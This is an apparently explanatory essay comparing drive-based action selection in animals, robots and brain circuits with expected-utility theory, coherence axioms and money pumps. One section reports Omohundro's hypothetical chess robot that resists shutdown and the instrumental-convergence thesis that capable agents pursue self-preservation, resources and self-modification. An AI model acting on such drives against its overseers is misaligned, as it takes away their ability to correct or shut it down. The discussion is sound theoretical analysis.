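# Action selection among competing drives as an alternative to utility maximization

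## Drives, utility and the dispute between them

An animal often has several needs that require different movements at the same moment. Biologists, psychologists and roboticists call settling such conflicts *action selection*. There are two broad ways to describe how an agent (an animal, a person, a robot or a program that acts) does this. In the first, separate drives such as hunger and fear compete, and the result of that competition determines what the agent does. In the second, the agent ranks all possible outcomes on a single numerical scale and takes the action that scores best on average. Economists and philosophers built a theory of rational choice on the second description, and some AI researchers argue that any sufficiently capable agent will end up fitting that theory. Other researchers doubt it, and animals are an obvious place to look for a counterexample.

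A mouse at the mouth of its burrow has had nothing to eat or drink since yesterday. There is seed to the left, a puddle to the right, and a cat asleep across the yard. The mouse runs to the puddle and drinks. Then the cat stirs, and the mouse bolts back to the burrow without eating any of the seed.

A *drive* is an internal tendency toward one kind of outcome, and its strength varies with the agent's state and surroundings. The mouse's drives include hunger, thirst and fear. Thirst was strongest at first, so the mouse drank. Drinking brought its body water back toward the *set point*, the level at which thirst subsides. Meanwhile, the cat stirred and fear became the strongest drive. This explanation does not assume that the mouse compared the value of a drink with the harm of dying.

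In terms of utility, the mouse had three options (puddle, seed, burrow), each with some chance of ending well or badly. While the cat slept, a drink was worth the small risk. Once the cat stirred, the risk grew and the burrow became the best option. In this account, the mouse's choice follows from calculating a single ranking of the options, without any competing parts.

Both accounts also fit experiments on real animals. In an experiment in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, mice learned to fetch drops of liquid food from a spout far from their shelter. The experimenters then added a fake predator that charged with noise and visual effects whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, although the mouse could still reach the food unharmed. Sated mice almost stopped collecting food, while hungry mice collected more. Fear can also outweigh hunger. In *A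 hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats*, a scrap of filter paper soaked in cat saliva near the food dish made food-restricted rats freeze more and seek food less. One can say that hunger outweighed fear in the mice, or that food had become more valuable to them, and the data so far don't distinguish between the two descriptions.

The drive account needs an *arbitration rule*, a procedure that turns the demands of all drives into one action. The simplest is *winner-take-all*, under which the strongest drive alone controls the action. Other rules allow compromise. *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) gives the example of a predator stalking two birds, which might head for the space between them in case one flies off. The rule an animal uses is hard to guess without experiments. In *Neural landscape diffusion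 resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) repeatedly let hungry and thirsty mice choose between food and water at equal distance, and compared the results with three obvious rules: satisfy one need completely and then the other, always serve whichever need is larger, or pick at random. The mice followed none of these rules, but stuck with one reward for a long run of trials and then suddenly switched.

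Many rules for choosing among drives seem to need a *common currency*, a single scale on which the agent compares the demands of all its drives. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure: the common currency*, argued that an animal with conflicting needs has to rank them, that ranking them requires a shared scale, and that pleasure is that scale. If he is right, the drive and utility accounts are closer than they look, because a shared scale for thirst, hunger and fear is already a good part of a utility function. It is only a part because an animal can use such a scale to compare the current strength of its urges without estimating what will happen next or how likely it is.

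### Expected utility and the four axioms

A *utility function* assigns one number to each outcome and so ranks outcomes from worse to better. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that action. *Expected utility maximization* means choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

In this made-up example, a drink is worth 10 to the mouse, a meal of seed 7, sitting in the burrow 0, and getting caught −50. While the cat sleeps, either trip carries a one-in-ten chance of capture. The puddle has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, the seed has 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−50) = 1.3, and the burrow has 0, so the mouse goes to the puddle. If the cat stirs and the chance of capture doubles, the puddle's expected utility drops to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, and the mouse should be in its burrow.

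In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived such numbers from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, and Amsterdam is scored 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must score 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so scores of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work just as well, but Bangkok's score is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

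This only works if the traveler's preferences are orderly enough, and von Neumann and Morgenstern spelled out how orderly in four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that for any two options the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or holds them exactly equal. This requirement may fail when the options are very unlike each other. For example, someone might have no ranking between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, yet not regard these outcomes as equally good.

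*Transitivity* requires that an agent which likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A buyer who compares cars by whatever feature stands out in each pair, such as speed in the first, safety in the second and beauty in the third, could easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent whose strongest drive settles each comparison might also have circular preferences, since a different drive could be strongest each time.

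*Continuity* requires that, for any good, middling and bad option, there are some odds at which a gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for sure. It follows that no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs any gain. Many people who say they would accept no chance of dying to gain $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

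*Independence* requires that an agent that likes B at least as much as A still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case where many people violate it. One of 100 lottery tickets is drawn. The safe option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the other 66. Many people choose the safe option. But if those last 66 tickets pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the risky one, although the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same.

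Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The theorem leaves open whether any given agent, or any *sensible* agent, satisfies the axioms.

### The three-item money pump

The usual reason for thinking that a sensible agent would satisfy them is a *coherence argument*, an argument that an agent which does not act as an expected utility maximizer will lose something it values. The best-known kind is the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

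Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets its version in a dean's office in 1955. A new hire holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The new hire prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him only $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to him than two ranks. So he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now holds his original contract and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

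One objection is that the professor would avoid this trap if he saw it coming, and with the original offers he could. If he knows there will be exactly three, he can see that he would accept the last one and end up with A minus his payments, so he refuses the second and leaves with C. Gustafsson grants this but rearranges the offers so that a professor who looks ahead still pays. Adapted to the dean's example, the first offer is to keep A for good for $20. If the professor declines, the dean will later offer B, and if he refuses that too, the dean will finally offer C. Reasoning backward, the professor sees that he would take C over A at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes his present choice one between A minus $20 and B, and if he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing everything,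 but he can't trust himself to refuse C, because his preferences are cyclic.

Drives that rise and fall don't produce cyclic preferences by themselves. Gustafsson defines an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. When a mouse drinks, eats and then drinks again, water for the parched mouse is therefore a different outcome from water for the mouse that has just drunk. The mouse's preferences would be cyclic if, in a single unchanging state, it preferred water to seed, seed to shelter, and shelter to water.

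Gustafsson defends all four axioms with money-pump arguments, though for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* objects that these arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false.

### Why the dispute matters for AI

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for nearly anything. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, lists the usual candidates for these intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement, and acquiring resources.

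The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made much the same prediction earlier and tied it to utility. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) described a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because a robot that is off wins no more games. He also considered a robot with two goals, chess and checkers, and proposed a utility function to weigh one against the other. He argued that an agent without a utility function can lose resources for nothing in return, and that an AI able to inspect and improve itself would have a reason to remove that weakness. If he is right, an agent built with many drives will turn into a maximizer, and predictions about maximizers, including that they resist being switched off, will apply to it too. Otherwise, those predictions need a separate argument for agents with many drives, and that argument might fail.

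(There is a trap in the vocabulary. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses "drives" for the instrumental subgoals themselves, such as getting resources. Hunger is a drive in the sense defined above, while a chess robot's interest in staying switched on is a drive only in his.)

### Mechanism, description and development

"Is this agent a utility maximizer?" can mean at least three things: what mechanism is inside the agent, what function could describe its behavior from outside, or what the agent would become under pressure. People often switch between these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement about drives.

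In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2014) calls a value scale "proximal" if it plays a part in the process that selects actions, and "ultimate" if it only captures a pattern in the resulting behavior. One of his examples is a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it bumps into, including other slugs and their eggs, but does not eat its own eggs while laying them. A utility function that ranks the slug's own eggs above a meal would predict this behavior, but the scale would only be ultimate, because no such valuation takes place inside the slug. It doesn't eat the eggs because laying them releases a hormone that inhibits movement of its mouth. A conventional chess program does have a proximal scale, since it assigns a number to each position it examines and uses the numbers to pick a move.

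A person can be like the slug in this respect. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities (2017)*, an essay defending expected utility, describes a hypothetical hospital administrator who saves as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. His spending has to look *as if* he put one consistent price on a life, because otherwise he could save more people by moving money around. Yet he may never have thought of a figure, and may find the idea repugnant. The essay states explicitly that the argument proves nothing about what he thinks.

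Utility functions can also describe any behavior if nobody restricts the outcomes they may rank. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behavior is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates exactly that history above all others. For example, a robot twitching on the floor maximizes a function that ranks twitching on the floor highest. That some function fits an animal's behavior therefore predicts nothing about what the animal will do tomorrow. To make a prediction that can be checked, one has to say in advance what the function ranks, such as meals, offspring or money.

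Omohundro's argument is about how an agent develops. The agent need not contain a utility function today, as long as something pushes it toward one. He notes that rivals and natural selection push only against weaknesses that somebody is exploiting now, whereas an AI examining its own design could look for every possible weakness. According to AI Impacts, for this push to change an agent without outside intervention, the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency in its preferences, stand to lose enough for the problem to be worth its attention, want to fix it for that reason, and be able to alter its own preferences. Unlike a mouse, which can't rewrite its thirst, a program with access to its own code could perhaps make such a change. Its developers also have preferences about how it behaves, and they might rewrite it first.

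## How animals choose between competing needs

Psychologists and ethologists (biologists who study animal behavior) proposed rules for how animals choose between competing drives long before anyone could record from hundreds of neurons at once. Most of the proposals were only rough outlines. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, turned several of them into working programs for a simulated animal, which required specifying each model's inputs, how it computes the strength of a drive, and how it selects the winner. Some of the original proposals had left out at least one of these.

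### From Hull's drives to the final common path

The American psychologist Clark Hull placed a drive between stimulus and behavior. Many stimuli affect whether an animal feeds, such as an empty stomach or the smell of food. In a drive model, these stimuli all contribute to a single drive, which makes every kind of feeding behavior more likely, including searching, approaching and chewing. In Tyrrell's account, the strength of a drive is habit strength, which comes from learning, times stimulus strength, which is some unspecified combination of internal and external stimuli. The strongest drive wins, and the animal then performs whichever action suits that drive best, though the theory doesn't explain how the animal finds that action.

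Hull also expected need to energize activity in general, but this prediction failed. According to a textbook summary, Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, hunger and thirst bring out the particular behaviors that evolution has fitted to them, rather than making an animal more active overall. Hunger changes how an animal works for a food only if the animal has already had a chance to learn what that food is worth to it when hungry. More recently, *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* separated need from the motivation to act on it. Hull's successors usually treated these as one quantity, but they may be two.

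Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, pictured each type of behavior as a reservoir of water. A tap runs all the time and slowly fills the reservoir, which presses on a valve. External stimuli pull on the same valve, like weights on a scale pan, and inhibition from higher brain centers holds it shut. In his 1950 version the net force on the valve is

Sp + kR − S,

where Sp is the strength of the external stimulus, R is the amount of water, k converts water into pressure, and S is the inhibition. More force means a faster flow and a more intense performance. Performing the behavior drains the reservoir.

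A hypothetical fish that attacks rivals has k = 1 and S = 10. A rival at close range counts for 8, so the fish attacks once the reservoir holds more than 2. A crude dummy counts for only 3, so the fish attacks it only if the reservoir holds more than 7. If no rival comes, the water keeps rising, and above 10 the fish attacks even with no target present. This result was part of the model's appeal, because fighting fish that have gone long enough without a rival will eventually display at nothing, and cats without prey will stalk prey that isn't there.

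The ethologist Robert Hinde objected in 1959 that such behavior can be explained without stored energy and that the store is unrealistic. The model also describes the strength of only one drive at a time, so explaining how a fish chooses between attacking and eating requires two reservoirs and a further rule, such as Hull's.

Nikolaas Tinbergen, a fellow founder of ethology, arranged the competition in levels. Activation comes mostly from internal sources such as hormones and enters at the top, in a center for a broad function such as reproduction or getting food. It can't flow further down until the right external stimulus removes a block. In a male stickleback, for example, the sight of another male in his territory might unblock the center for fighting. The block lifts when the weighted sum of the relevant stimuli passes a critical value. Centers on the same level inhibit each other, so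 usually one wins at each level. Activation moves down through narrower and narrower centers until it reaches a final act such as eating. The higher centers control the searching that comes before that act.

Tyrrell found this description too ambiguous to program and substituted a more general hierarchy. Gerard Baerends, who studied herring gulls, drew a related scheme in which incubating, escaping and preening suppress one another, and a center that has become active tends to stay active for some time. This persistence can help prevent an animal from switching rapidly between activities when two drives are almost equally strong, which competition between drives alone can't do.

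In 1975, David McFarland and Richard Sibly described where drives compete. Every drive has to act through the same body, so all the candidate actions meet at a *behavioral final common path*, and only one gets through at a time. As Tyrrell uses the idea, the path's inputs are the candidate actions from all the drives. The idea requires a single winner but doesn't specify how to compute each candidate's strength.

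An animal's choice can depend on whether its drives or its possible actions compete. Suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty. Eating seed scores 10 for hunger and 0 for thirst, drinking from a puddle scores the reverse, and eating a juicy fruit scores 7 for each. If the drives compete first and the animal then takes the best action for the winning drive, it never eats the fruit. If the actions compete on their total scores across both drives, eating the fruit wins with 14 against 10 for each alternative. Eating the fruit is a *compromise action*, one that is not the best for any single drive but serves several fairly well.

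The assumption that an animal can perform only one action at a time is too strong for some cases, since people can chew gum while they walk. It works well enough when the choice is between eating and drinking in different places.

### Dithering and the value of staying put

An animal that always acts on its larger deficit can deteriorate even with food and water both in reach. The problem is *dithering*, which means switching between drives so often that the losses from switching cancel the gains from eating and drinking.

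Suppose an animal takes 10 time steps to walk between food and water. Its hunger and thirst each rise by 1 per time step, and a bite or sip takes one time step and removes 5 from the corresponding deficit. The animal starts at the food with a hunger of 52 and a thirst of 50. It takes a bite, which leaves hunger at 48 and thirst at 51. Thirst is now greater, so it walks to the water, where it arrives with hunger at 58 and thirst at 61. After a sip, hunger is 59 and thirst is 57, so it walks back to the food and arrives with hunger at 69 and thirst at 67. It has spent 20 of the 22 time steps walking, and both deficits have risen by 17.

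If it stays for *n* bites and then *n* sips, a round trip takes 20 + 2*n* steps. Each deficit rises by that amount and falls by 5*n*, so the change per cycle is

20 + 2*n* − 5*n* = 20 − 3*n*.

Hunger still rises by 2 per cycle if the animal takes six bites per visit, but falls by 1 if it takes seven. Longer visits reduce the share of time spent walking, but they leave the other need unmet for longer. Between the last sip of one visit and the first sip of the next, thirst rises by 27 if the animal takes seven bites and by 40 if it takes twenty. The best length of stay therefore also depends on how dangerous a large deficit is.

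Tyrrell's remedy is to let external stimuli count toward the drive. Food looks more attractive from close up, which keeps the animal eating after thirst has become the larger deficit. Another remedy is *persistence*, a bias in favor of whatever the animal is already doing. If the animal in the example switches only when the other deficit is larger by more than 15, it settles into visits of seven bites after a shorter first one. The animal doesn't need to know how far away the water is, but a fixed bias therefore suits only some distances, and evolution or learning has to tune it. With food and water 30 steps apart, the same animal would still leave after seven bites, although it needs at least 21 to gain anything.

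Persistence can lead an animal to make a worse choice. In *Sunk Cost*, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe had pigeons work toward a requirement of 30 pecks and let them switch, at various points, to an alternative that always required the same number of pecks. In three experiments, the pigeons tended to finish the original task even when switching would have taken fewer pecks. The experiments involved no second need, so they are evidence of a bias toward completing tasks, not of how pigeons settle conflicts between drives.

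### The basal ganglia as a central switch

*The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) proposes that vertebrates have a specialized organ for this competition, the basal ganglia. These connected structures deep in the brain are best known for their part in Parkinson's disease.

One argument for a central switch is that it needs fewer connections. If every behavior inhibits every other behavior directly, *n* behaviors need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If each behavior instead has one connection to the switch and one back, they need only 2*n*. For ten behaviors, that is 90 connections with direct inhibition and 20 with a switch. An eleventh behavior adds 20 connections in the first case and 2 in the second. This saving is a reason a central switch might have evolved, but it doesn't show that one did.

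In the proposed mechanism, many parts of the brain can specify an action, and several do so at once. Each sends its command toward the muscles and also sends a signal to the basal ganglia. The signal carries the action's *salience*, a single number for how urgent the action is. The salience of feeding, for example, depends on the animal's energy reserves and on whether food is present. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing across a group of neurons could specify the action, while the overall intensity of the firing gives its salience. The basal ganglia can then compare feeding with fleeing without any information about what either involves. Salience is therefore a common currency in the sense used in the earlier discussion of pleasure, though this doesn't settle whether it is utility.

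The basal ganglia block every action by default. Their output neurons fire constantly, at around 60 spikes per second in primates, and inhibit the neurons they connect to. An action can go ahead when its own output neurons fall silent. Humphries and Gurney's *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* revisits the 2001 computer model that showed how this could work. The striatum, the main input structure, sends focused inhibition to the output neurons of each competing action, in proportion to its salience. Another structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites all the output neurons at once. For the most salient action, the inhibition outweighs the excitation, so its output neurons fall silent. The output neurons for the other actions keep firing at the same rate or faster.

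The same circuit also switches between actions. When a more urgent command arrives, it increases activity in the subthalamic nucleus, which restores inhibition of the current action while the striatum lifts inhibition of the new one. Redgrave and colleagues call this *clean switching*. A competitor with a slight lead should win quickly and completely, and the losers should not interfere with its movements. Because such a switch could also flip back and forth between closely matched actions, they add a feedback loop that strengthens the current winner.

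Experiments on animals support the idea that the basal ganglia act as a brake. When researchers used drugs to remove the inhibition from a region that controls orienting movements, rats seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers, and biting it if they could. When the brain can't lift the inhibition from any action, animals stop moving, and only very strong stimuli can get them going. These findings show that basal ganglia output gates movement, but they are weaker evidence that the basal ganglia choose the winning action by comparing saliences.

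### A robot with hunger and fear

In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) tested whether the circuit could control a wheeled robot, 6 centimeters across, in a walled arena 55 centimeters square. Small cylinders represented food, and lit corners represented nests. The robot had five behaviors: seek a wall, follow a wall, seek a cylinder, pick it up, and deposit it. Simulated fear fell with time spent in the arena. Simulated hunger rose with time and dropped when the robot delivered a cylinder to a nest.

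Each behavior's salience was a weighted sum. For seeking a cylinder it was

−0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper − 0.06 × fear + 0.45 × hunger,

where "cylinder" is +1 if the robot detects one and −1 if not, and "gripper" is +1 if it is holding something and −1 if not. A similar sum for following a wall put a weight of +0.21 on fear. Consider a robot beside a wall with an empty gripper and no cylinder in range. With fear at 1 and hunger at 0, wall-following scores 0.44 and cylinder-seeking 0.18, so the robot hugs the wall, much as a rat does in a strange place. With fear at 0 and hunger at 1, the scores are 0.23 and 0.69, and it goes looking for food.

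Over five trials of five minutes each, the circuit fully released one behavior and blocked the rest on 84.4% of time steps. On 10.1% of steps, the robot continued a behavior that was no longer the most salient, which a plain winner-take-all rule would have dropped. The researchers had tuned the weights by hand until the robot behaved sensibly, so its success shows that the circuit can choose between behaviors but shows little about how a rat computes salience.

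In a further experiment, Prescott and colleagues added 0.4 to the salience of every behavior. This left the ranking unchanged, so a rule that picks the largest number would have chosen as before. But the robot repeatedly approached a cylinder, backed up to make room for its gripper, then went back to seeking the cylinder before grasping it. It completed no foraging sequences in five trials. In this circuit, then, the absolute strength of the drives matters as well as their order. The researchers compare the result with the disrupted behavior of animals in strong conflict.

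Dopamine, a chemical that adjusts how strongly the striatum responds to its inputs, also affects selection. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, varied simulated dopamine in the same robot. With too little, the robot slowed down and eventually failed to start moving, though raising the saliences partly restored movement. With too much, losing behaviors leaked into the winner's movements, and the robot could switch more often. People and animals with disturbed dopamine have similar symptoms, including the slowness of Parkinson's disease.

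### Trouble with the two pathways

Two main pathways lead from the striatum to the output neurons. The direct pathway silences these neurons, which releases an action. The indirect pathway runs through other structures first, and researchers disagree about what it does. In the older "Go/No-go" view, it suppresses the same action that the direct pathway promotes, whereas in the "Co-activation" view it suppresses competing actions.

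In Li and Jin (2023), *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection*, mice learned to press the left lever if the levers had been withdrawn for two seconds and the right lever if they had been withdrawn for eight. During the long wait, a trained mouse first went to the left and then crossed to the right, so the researchers could observe its choice change. As it crossed, one group of basal ganglia output neurons gradually fired less and another gradually fired more. The difference between the two groups closely tracked the mouse's choice, as we would expect if these neurons control selection.

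The results for the indirect pathway were harder to interpret. Temporarily silencing it improved the mice's choices and stimulating it made them worse, as the Go/No-go view predicts. But destroying its neurons also made choices worse, which fits the Co-activation view. Li and Jin propose that the indirect pathway contains two interacting circuits with opposite effects, so that its influence on choice first rises and then falls as its activity increases. If so, more inhibition doesn't always have the same effect on behavior. The mice were choosing between two ways to get the same sugar reward, so it is still unknown whether the same holds when hunger competes with thirst.

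Anatomists have also shown that the 2001 model oversimplifies one of its structures, the globus pallidus. Humphries and Gurney note that this structure contains at least two populations of neurons with different inputs and targets, while the model has only one. They concede that the model was flawed from the outset but defend it as useful.

### Mice between food and water

Richman and colleagues designed their experiment on hungry and thirsty mice around an old puzzle. Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass.

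The experimenters held each mouse's head still and placed two spouts equally close to its mouth, one for water and one for salted liquid food. An odor told the mouse that both were available, and its first lick determined which one it got, about five microliters at a time. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse was full. The main results come from 15 mice and 22 sessions.

The mice's long runs and sudden switches rule out the three simple rules. Those rules predict one block of each reward, regular alternation once the needs are even, or runs no longer than chance would give. When the two needs were about equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and they generally did so more than 80% of the time even as the opposite need grew. The run lengths fit a process in which a run has a roughly 6% chance of ending at each choice, which gives an average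 run of about 16 choices.

The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, but its previous choice predicted its next one better than the size of its needs did. The researchers had no direct measure of need, so they counted how many more food or water rewards the mouse went on to take before it stopped. Their measure of need therefore comes from the same record of choices that it is supposed to explain.

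The persistence is striking because these mice only had to move their tongues the other way to switch. In the foraging example, a bias toward staying is worthwhile because it saves 10 steps of walking. Freely moving mice that had to cross a chamber between rewards made similar runs of choices, so the mice probably weren't calculating the effort of each switch. A general tendency to persist, useful where food and water are far apart, would explain the runs better.

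The researchers also made mice thirsty by using light to activate neurons that normally respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. During a ten-second burst of stimulation, hungry mice with no need for water sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes kept eating. Water choices continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Only two mice took part in this version, but the result counts against any rule in which a given level of thirst and hunger always produces the same choice.

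### A state that wanders between two wells

To find out what maintained the persistence, Richman and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice. They looked at the second before the odor, when the mouse couldn't know whether the next trial would offer a reward. About 20% of the neurons already carried information about what the mouse would choose. These neurons were spread over the hypothalamus (a region that regulates basic bodily needs), the midbrain, the striatum and the frontal cortex. The result didn't depend on whether the mouse had received a reward on the previous trial, so the activity wasn't just a lingering effect of the last reward.

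Their model treats this activity as the position of a ball on a landscape with two wells, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well. At each moment the ball moves according to

velocity = *a* × (downhill slope) + *b* × (random noise).

If the ball is in the food zone when a reward becomes available, the mouse goes for food. Eating makes the food well shallower, so noise can push the ball out more easily. The needs therefore affect the mouse's actions only indirectly, by changing how likely the ball is to be in one place or the other.

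The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between dithering and getting stuck. With too much noise, the ball hops constantly between wells, and with too little, it stays in one long after the corresponding need has shrunk. The researchers fitted both constants, along with the weight of hunger and thirst relative to other needs, to the mice's choices, so it is only moderately impressive that the simulated mice then made runs of the right length.

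Other predictions tested the model more strictly. Because the ball keeps drifting, a mouse that has to wait longer between choices should switch more often even if its needs stay the same. Mice did so, although the data had considerable scatter. The model also correctly predicted that neural activity would predict the next choice poorly just before a switch, when the ball is near the ridge between the wells.

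The model has no central switch, and in the recordings no single region seemed to control the changes from food to water, though the probes reached only a small fraction of the brain. This need not contradict the basal ganglia account, because the wandering state could determine which of two licks has the higher salience, and the basal ganglia could then release that lick. Redgrave and colleagues themselves expected much selection to happen elsewhere in the brain, without a dedicated switch.

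### Recent work on flies and mice

In most classical models, hunger and thirst grow independently and interact only when they compete to control behavior. Some neurons link them earlier. Dunning, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *The parasubthalamic nucleus refeeding ensemble delays feeding initiation and hastens water drinking*, studied neurons that become active when a food-deprived mouse gets food again. Activity in these neurons delays the start of eating and makes the mouse drink sooner. *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* reports a comparable effect in fruit flies. Activating one set of neurons made flies seek water even after they had drunk their fill, and strongly reduced feeding. These findings look more like Tinbergen's mutually inhibiting centers than like separate hunger and thirst signals compared by a neutral mechanism.

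Needs can also change how animals respond to cues that predict food. The mice in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* learned that one tone meant food and another meant water, and hunger selectively gated how their dopamine neurons responded to such cues. Gating is closer to multiplication than to Lorenz's addition. Multiplying hunger by cue strength gives zero when there is no cue, so hunger alone cannot produce the behavior, whereas enough of it can if the two are added.

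In *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding, and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, Ladd and Simpson (2025) report the result that is hardest to explain with a single switch. They gave fruit flies pairwise choices between grooming, feeding and courting. The flies usually groomed first, but would feed if they were starved enough, or court if a suitable female was present. Like the mice, the flies acted in bouts and didn't fully satisfy one drive before turning to the next, though the flies' bouts were short.

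Ladd and Simpson found no gene or group of neurons that affected all three decisions, and suggest that a separate circuit may make each one. A fly with such circuits would need no common currency, but its three pairwise rankings would not necessarily be consistent. It could in principle prefer grooming to feeding, feeding to courting, and courting to grooming.

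## Whether animals behave as if they maximized utility

If a fly preferred activity A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ranking of activities would fit its preferences. Experimenters have looked for such circular preferences in insects, birds, worms and monkeys, and have found a few. They are hard to interpret, because an animal can have circular preferences between foods while consistently maximizing something else, such as its energy intake.

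### McFarland's argument from consistent choice

David McFarland, one of the two biologists who proposed the behavioral final common path, argued that an animal with consistent choices behaves as if it maximized some quantity. Suppose a mouse in one fixed state always makes the same choice from the same options, and its choices are transitive: if it drinks rather than eats and eats rather than grooms, it also drinks rather than grooms. We can then give the activities it prefers higher numbers, say 3 for drinking, 2 for eating and 1 for grooming. The mouse always does the available activity with the highest number.

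These numbers contain less information than a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. Only their order matters, so 100, 2 and 1 would describe the mouse equally well. To find out whether it values drinking much more than eating, an experimenter would have to offer it gambles, and its choices between gambles would have to satisfy continuity and independence too. The numbers also apply to only one state. After a long drink the mouse may prefer to eat, so a fuller description has to assign numbers to combinations of activity and state.

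The argument implies nothing about what happens in the brain. Slime molds have no neurons, but *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing* reports that they choose transitively between pairs of options. In an animal with competing drives, a winner-take-all rule would be enough to produce transitive choices. If each activity has a certain strength in a given state and the strongest wins, the animal appears to maximize strength. Its choices can be circular only if an activity's strength depends on the alternative.

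Economists have a stricter test than transitivity between pairs. Suppose a mouse gets seeds and sips of water by pressing a lever. It has 12 presses, and each seed takes 1 press and each sip takes 2. It chooses 4 seeds and 4 sips, although it could have had 8 seeds and 2 sips. Later, in the same state, it has 18 presses, and each seed takes 2 presses and each sip takes 1. Now it chooses 8 seeds and 2 sips, although it could have had 7 seeds and 4 sips, three more seeds than in its first choice and the same number of sips. No utility function fits both choices if more food is always better. Choices between single items can't reveal this kind of inconsistency, because they don't involve amounts. *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long, passed a test of this kind with two bacterial foods.

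### Fitness and the quantity an animal appears to maximize

When biologists say that an animal maximizes something, they often mean *fitness*, which is roughly its success in leaving offspring. They expect behavior to promote fitness because natural selection favors traits that help animals leave more descendants. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) explains that models of foraging usually replace fitness with the rate of energy gain, which is easier to measure.

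An animal can't use fitness itself to choose its next meal. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, point out that fitness depends on outcomes over more than a lifetime, but an animal needs feedback soon enough to learn from it. The animal therefore has to rely on other signals, such as taste or a full stomach, which may stop tracking fitness when conditions change.

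In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings chose between two options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. One option signalled early on whether food was coming. The birds could not act on this information, yet they strongly preferred the informative option even though it gave food less often. The preference disappeared when the signal came only just before the outcome. The researchers' explanation is that early bad news is useful in the wild, where a predator can abandon a chase once it is clear that the prey will escape. The starlings got less food in the laboratory because of this preference, but they behaved as if they were maximizing their intake in an environment where they could act on the news.

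Researchers also dispute whether natural selection maximizes fitness at all. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four versions of the claim and notes that it has a bad reputation in population genetics, although many other biologists still treat organisms as if they were trying to maximize fitness. Selection may also leave preferences inconsistent because, as Omohundro noted, it acts only against weaknesses that are currently being exploited.

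### Circular choices in bees, jays and worms

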